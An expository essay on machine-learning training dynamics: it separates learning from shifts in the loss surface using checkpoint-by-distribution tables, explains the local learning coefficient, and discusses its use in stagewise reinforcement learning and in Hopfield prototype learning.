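Suppose a network's training loss is 1.0 at one checkpoint (a saved copy of its parameters) and 1.3 at the next. If the data changed in between, the rise doesn't show that the network got worse, because the new data may simply be harder. Evaluating the old checkpoint on the new data separates the two effects. If its loss there is 1.6, learning lowered the loss by 0.3 while the movement of the surface raised it by 0.6. In general,

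$$L_{\text{new}}(w_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{old}}(w_{\text{old}}) = \big[L_{\text{new}}(w_{\text{new}}) - L_{\text{new}}(w_{\text{old}})\big] + \big[L_{\text{new}}(w_{\text{old}}) - L_{\text{old}}(w_{\text{old}})\big].$$

The first bracket compares two sets of parameters on the new surface, and the second compares two surfaces at the old parameters.

The split depends on the order. Suppose the new checkpoint has a loss of 1.2 on the old data:

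| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old checkpoint | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| New checkpoint | 1.2 | 1.3 |

If we measure learning on the old data instead, it raised the loss by 0.2, and movement at the new parameters added another 0.1. The total is 0.3 in both splits, but the learning term changes sign because training helped on the new data and caused some forgetting of the old. Averaging the two learning terms would give a reduction of 0.05, which hides both the improvement and the forgetting.

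More frequent checkpoints reduce the disagreement. If the parameters and the surface both change smoothly, halving the interval between checkpoints roughly halves the total disagreement over the run. If the surface switches abruptly, a checkpoint saved at the switch removes the disagreement there, because the parameters are the same just before and just after it and the whole jump in loss comes from movement of the surface.

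However, the split doesn't identify causes. In the earlier example where retraining takes a learner from 10 to 7.5, the loss rises from $-25$ to about $-14$. The old model's loss on the new data is $-6.25$, so movement raised the loss by 18.75 and learning lowered it by about 7.8, but the surface moved only because the learner did.

### Every checkpoint on every distribution

For a long run, the table needs a row for each checkpoint and a column for each data distribution. Changes down a column show learning on a fixed surface, and changes along a row show movement of the surface at fixed parameters. The ordinary training curve lies along the diagonal. With 20 checkpoints and 20 distributions, the table takes 400 evaluations and no extra training.

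The trainer has to save everything that determined each surface. For a curriculum that includes the example weights, and for temporal-difference learning it includes the parameters that computed the targets. Evaluating every checkpoint in a column on the same examples keeps sampling noise from being mistaken for learning. The trainer should also save some checkpoints soon after each switch, or the table won't show the stability gap.

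Existing methods use parts of this table. *Sequential Changepoint Detection in Neural Networks with Checkpoints* (2020) scores earlier checkpoints on later data to detect a change of task, which is a comparison along a row. *LCA* (2019) makes comparisons within a column. It divides the change in loss on one training set among the parameters by multiplying each parameter's movement by its component of the gradient. Some entire layers moved, on average, in a direction that increased the loss, even while the network as a whole was learning.

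In *Efficient Hyperparameter Search for Non-Stationary Model Training*, Isik, Fahrbach and colleagues (2025) ranked models on 24 days of advertising data whose distribution kept shifting. The losses of five models with different designs and settings rose and fell together, and each varied far more over time than the models differed from one another. Subtracting the loss of a reference model trained on the same data removed most of the shared variation. This is enough to rank models, but the reference model is learning too, so the difference can't show how much any model has improved. A frozen checkpoint would be a better reference for measuring improvement.

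Even a fixed reference loss measures only the network's behaviour on the data used to compute it. Hoogland and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Late in training, it kept improving on typical sequences while getting worse on sequences with unusually large inputs. A reference loss computed on typical sequences would show only the improvement. It also would not detect any internal reorganisation that left the network's predictions unchanged.

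### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient (LLC) can detect some of these hidden changes because it measures the shape of the surface around a solution as well as its height. Near a minimum, let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of parameter space in which the loss is within $\epsilon$ of its lowest value. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

$$\epsilon^{\lambda},$$

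where $\lambda$ is the LLC (there may also be a logarithmic factor). If the loss is $w^2$, the range of acceptable values of $w$ is proportional to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so $\lambda$ is ½. If the loss is $w^4$, $\lambda$ is ¼, and a parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The LLC therefore distinguishes the last two cases, which the Hessian can't. A low LLC means that many changes to the parameters leave the loss almost the same. The solution therefore needs less precise specification, and researchers read a low LLC as a sign of simplicity.

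Nobody can compute this volume for a large network, so researchers estimate the LLC by sampling. Starting from the saved parameters $w^*$, they run a noisy descent with a pull back towards $w^*$ and measure how far the loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L(w)] - L(w^*)\big).$$

The factor $n\beta$ sets how strongly the sampler favours low loss. The theory assumes that $w^*$ is a local minimum, which a checkpoint in the middle of training usually isn't. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues can't guarantee that the estimates are accurate for transformers, but they trust the order of the estimates more than the exact values (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024).

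Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a two-layer language model and divided the run into stages at the plateaus of the LLC curve. They then looked for changes in the model that coincided with those stages:

| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | To predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Common short sequences of tokens |
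| 6,500–8,500 | To attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it |

They found no significant change in a fifth and final stage. Other random starts gave similar stages. The LLC fell in the third stage. It also fell late in the training of the linear-rule transformer, as many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero.

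The data distribution was fixed in both experiments, so the surface did not move during these stages. A sudden change in what a network can do is therefore not evidence that its landscape moved. The paper's title claims that degeneracy "drives" development, but the experiments show only that the two change together, and the paper leaves causation to future work.

### An LLC belongs to one surface

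Suppose a model outputs $ax_1 + bx_2$, its targets are all zero, and it has reached $a=b=0$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently in the data, the squared-error surface is a bowl in two dimensions and the LLC is 1. If $x_2$ is always zero in the next batch of data, $b$ no longer affects the loss and the LLC falls to ½. On a plot of the LLC over time, the model would seem to have become simpler, although neither parameter changed.

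Wang and colleagues used this dependence to compare individual attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information between tokens. They measured the heads' LLCs on the original training text and on computer code. By the end of training, two heads that copy earlier patterns had almost the same LLC on the training text, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Further tests showed that this head was more involved in predicting patterns with punctuation and special characters.

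The LLC therefore requires the same kind of table as the loss. Comparing checkpoints requires a fixed loss and distribution, and comparing distributions requires a fixed checkpoint. If the loss or distribution changes during a run, values along the table's diagonal mix the effects of learning with those of the moving surface.

### A fixed surface from changing experience

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) applies the LLC to reinforcement learning in an unchanging environment, where the expected return is a fixed surface even though the agent's experience changes. The paper uses regret, defined as the best possible return minus the policy's own, so lower is better.

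The average regret in a store of old episodes describes the policies that collected them. To estimate the regret of a different policy $w$, Elliott and colleagues weight each episode by how much more likely it is under $w$ than under the policy $w_i$ that produced it. Let $g_i$ be the regret of episode $i$ and $p_i(w)$ its probability under $w$. For $n$ episodes, the estimate is

$$G_n(w) = \frac{g_1\,p_1(w)/p_1(w_1) + \dots + g_n\,p_n(w)/p_n(w_n)}{n}.$$

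The environment contributes the same factor to both probabilities, so the agent can compute the ratio from its own action probabilities. The average of this estimate is the true regret $G(w)$, whichever policies collected the data.

The corridor robot shows how this works, using return in place of regret. At a probability of 0.1 of stepping forward, it succeeds in 9% of attempts. A success is $0.25/0.09 \approx 2.8$ times as likely at a probability of 0.5, so weighting each success by 2.8 gives the correct return of $0.09 \times 2.8 \approx 0.25$. Data collected at 0.4 give the same answer with a weight of about 1.04. (The surrogate used in policy optimisation reweights only the actions, so it matches the return only near the old policy.) The weighting adds noise, and each weighted attempt at 0.1 has more than three times the variance of an attempt made at 0.5. The method also fails if the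 new policy does something that the old one never does.

With a fixed surface, Elliott and colleagues can extend an existing theory of Bayesian learning. They study an idealised learner that spreads probability over all policies and favours those with low estimated regret. After $n$ episodes, the region around a local minimum $w_0$ is favoured when

$$n\,G_n(w_0) + \lambda \log n$$

is low. With little data, the learner can therefore prefer a simple policy to a better but more complex one. If the simple policy's regret is 0.1 higher and its LLC is 10 lower, the preference switches after about 650 episodes. The surface itself doesn't change. More data gives regret more weight relative to simplicity.

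This suggests that regret should fall in steps while the LLC rises in steps. Elliott and colleagues looked for this pattern in a small grid world, where a mouse has to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 floor and earns less reward the longer it takes. In their main setting, the cheese is in the top-left corner with probability 0.4 and otherwise at a random position. They trained a convolutional network with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method. There are only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly at every checkpoint.

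| Phase | Behaviour | Mean LLC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the corner, passing through the cheese where possible | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

The means come from 25 runs with different random starts. At each transition, regret fell rapidly and the LLC rose rapidly, a pattern called "opposing staircases". The average values of regret and the LLC for the three phases did not lie on a straight line, so the LLC wasn't simply a restatement of regret. Within phase 3, the LLC declined gradually while the policy hardly changed. The size of the weights grew steadily, with no staircase.

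When the mouse lost less by taking longer and the cheese was in the corner less often, training sometimes went directly from phase 1 to phase 3. The 25 runs used the settings that gave the highest proportion of runs with two transitions, so they don't show how often training goes through all three phases.

A fixed reference can miss a transition. Elliott and colleagues also re-estimated the LLC using only episodes with the cheese in the corner. Phases 2 and 3 are both optimal in these episodes, so regret is zero in both and can't be used to detect the transition between them. The LLC estimate still often spiked or changed slope at the transition, but it was much noisier than the original estimate.

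Gaps remain between the theory and the experiment. Nobody has proved that gradient descent follows the preferences of the idealised learner. The main theorem also requires that no possible episode earn more than the best expected return from its starting state. That holds in deterministic environments like this one, but not in a game of chance where a lucky draw can beat the best expected return. The sampler probably biases the LLC estimates by an unknown amount. REINFORCE trained the mouse on fresh episodes from its current policy, so the experiment doesn't test how well importance weighting works on old data.

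### A branching tree on fixed data

Even a tree that looks like Waddington's drawing can form without the surface moving. In *A Waddington landscape for prototype learning in generalized Hopfield networks*, Boukacem, Leary and colleagues (2023) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from a fixed set of 200 images. Its hidden layer contains 100 "memories", each a set of weights that can be displayed as an image. An exponent, $n$, sets how strongly the network favours memories that closely match the input.

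With $n=30$, all the memories first came to look like a 1. They then moved together to a mixture of digits, where some turned back towards 1 and the rest went on to a mixture of 4, 7 and 9. Further splits produced the other digits, in largely the same order across runs. With $n=3$, the memories spread out at about the same time, with no clear sequence of splits.

These splits happen at saddles. Nearly identical memories approach a saddle together, and small differences between them determine which way each one leaves. The loss surface is a function of all the memories and their labels, so the whole network is one point descending it, and branches form when the coordinates for different memories move apart. Waddington's branches, by contrast, are alternative routes for a single ball. The surface for any one memory changes as the others move, which Boukacem and colleagues compare to the ropes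 and pegs under Waddington's landscape. But the data, targets and surface for the network as a whole stay the same.

Boukacem and colleagues also found saddle-node bifurcations, which create or remove the mixtures that the memories approach before they split. These bifurcations occur when $n$ differs from one run to another. Within a run $n$ is constant, so the memories split without a bifurcation of the loss surface.
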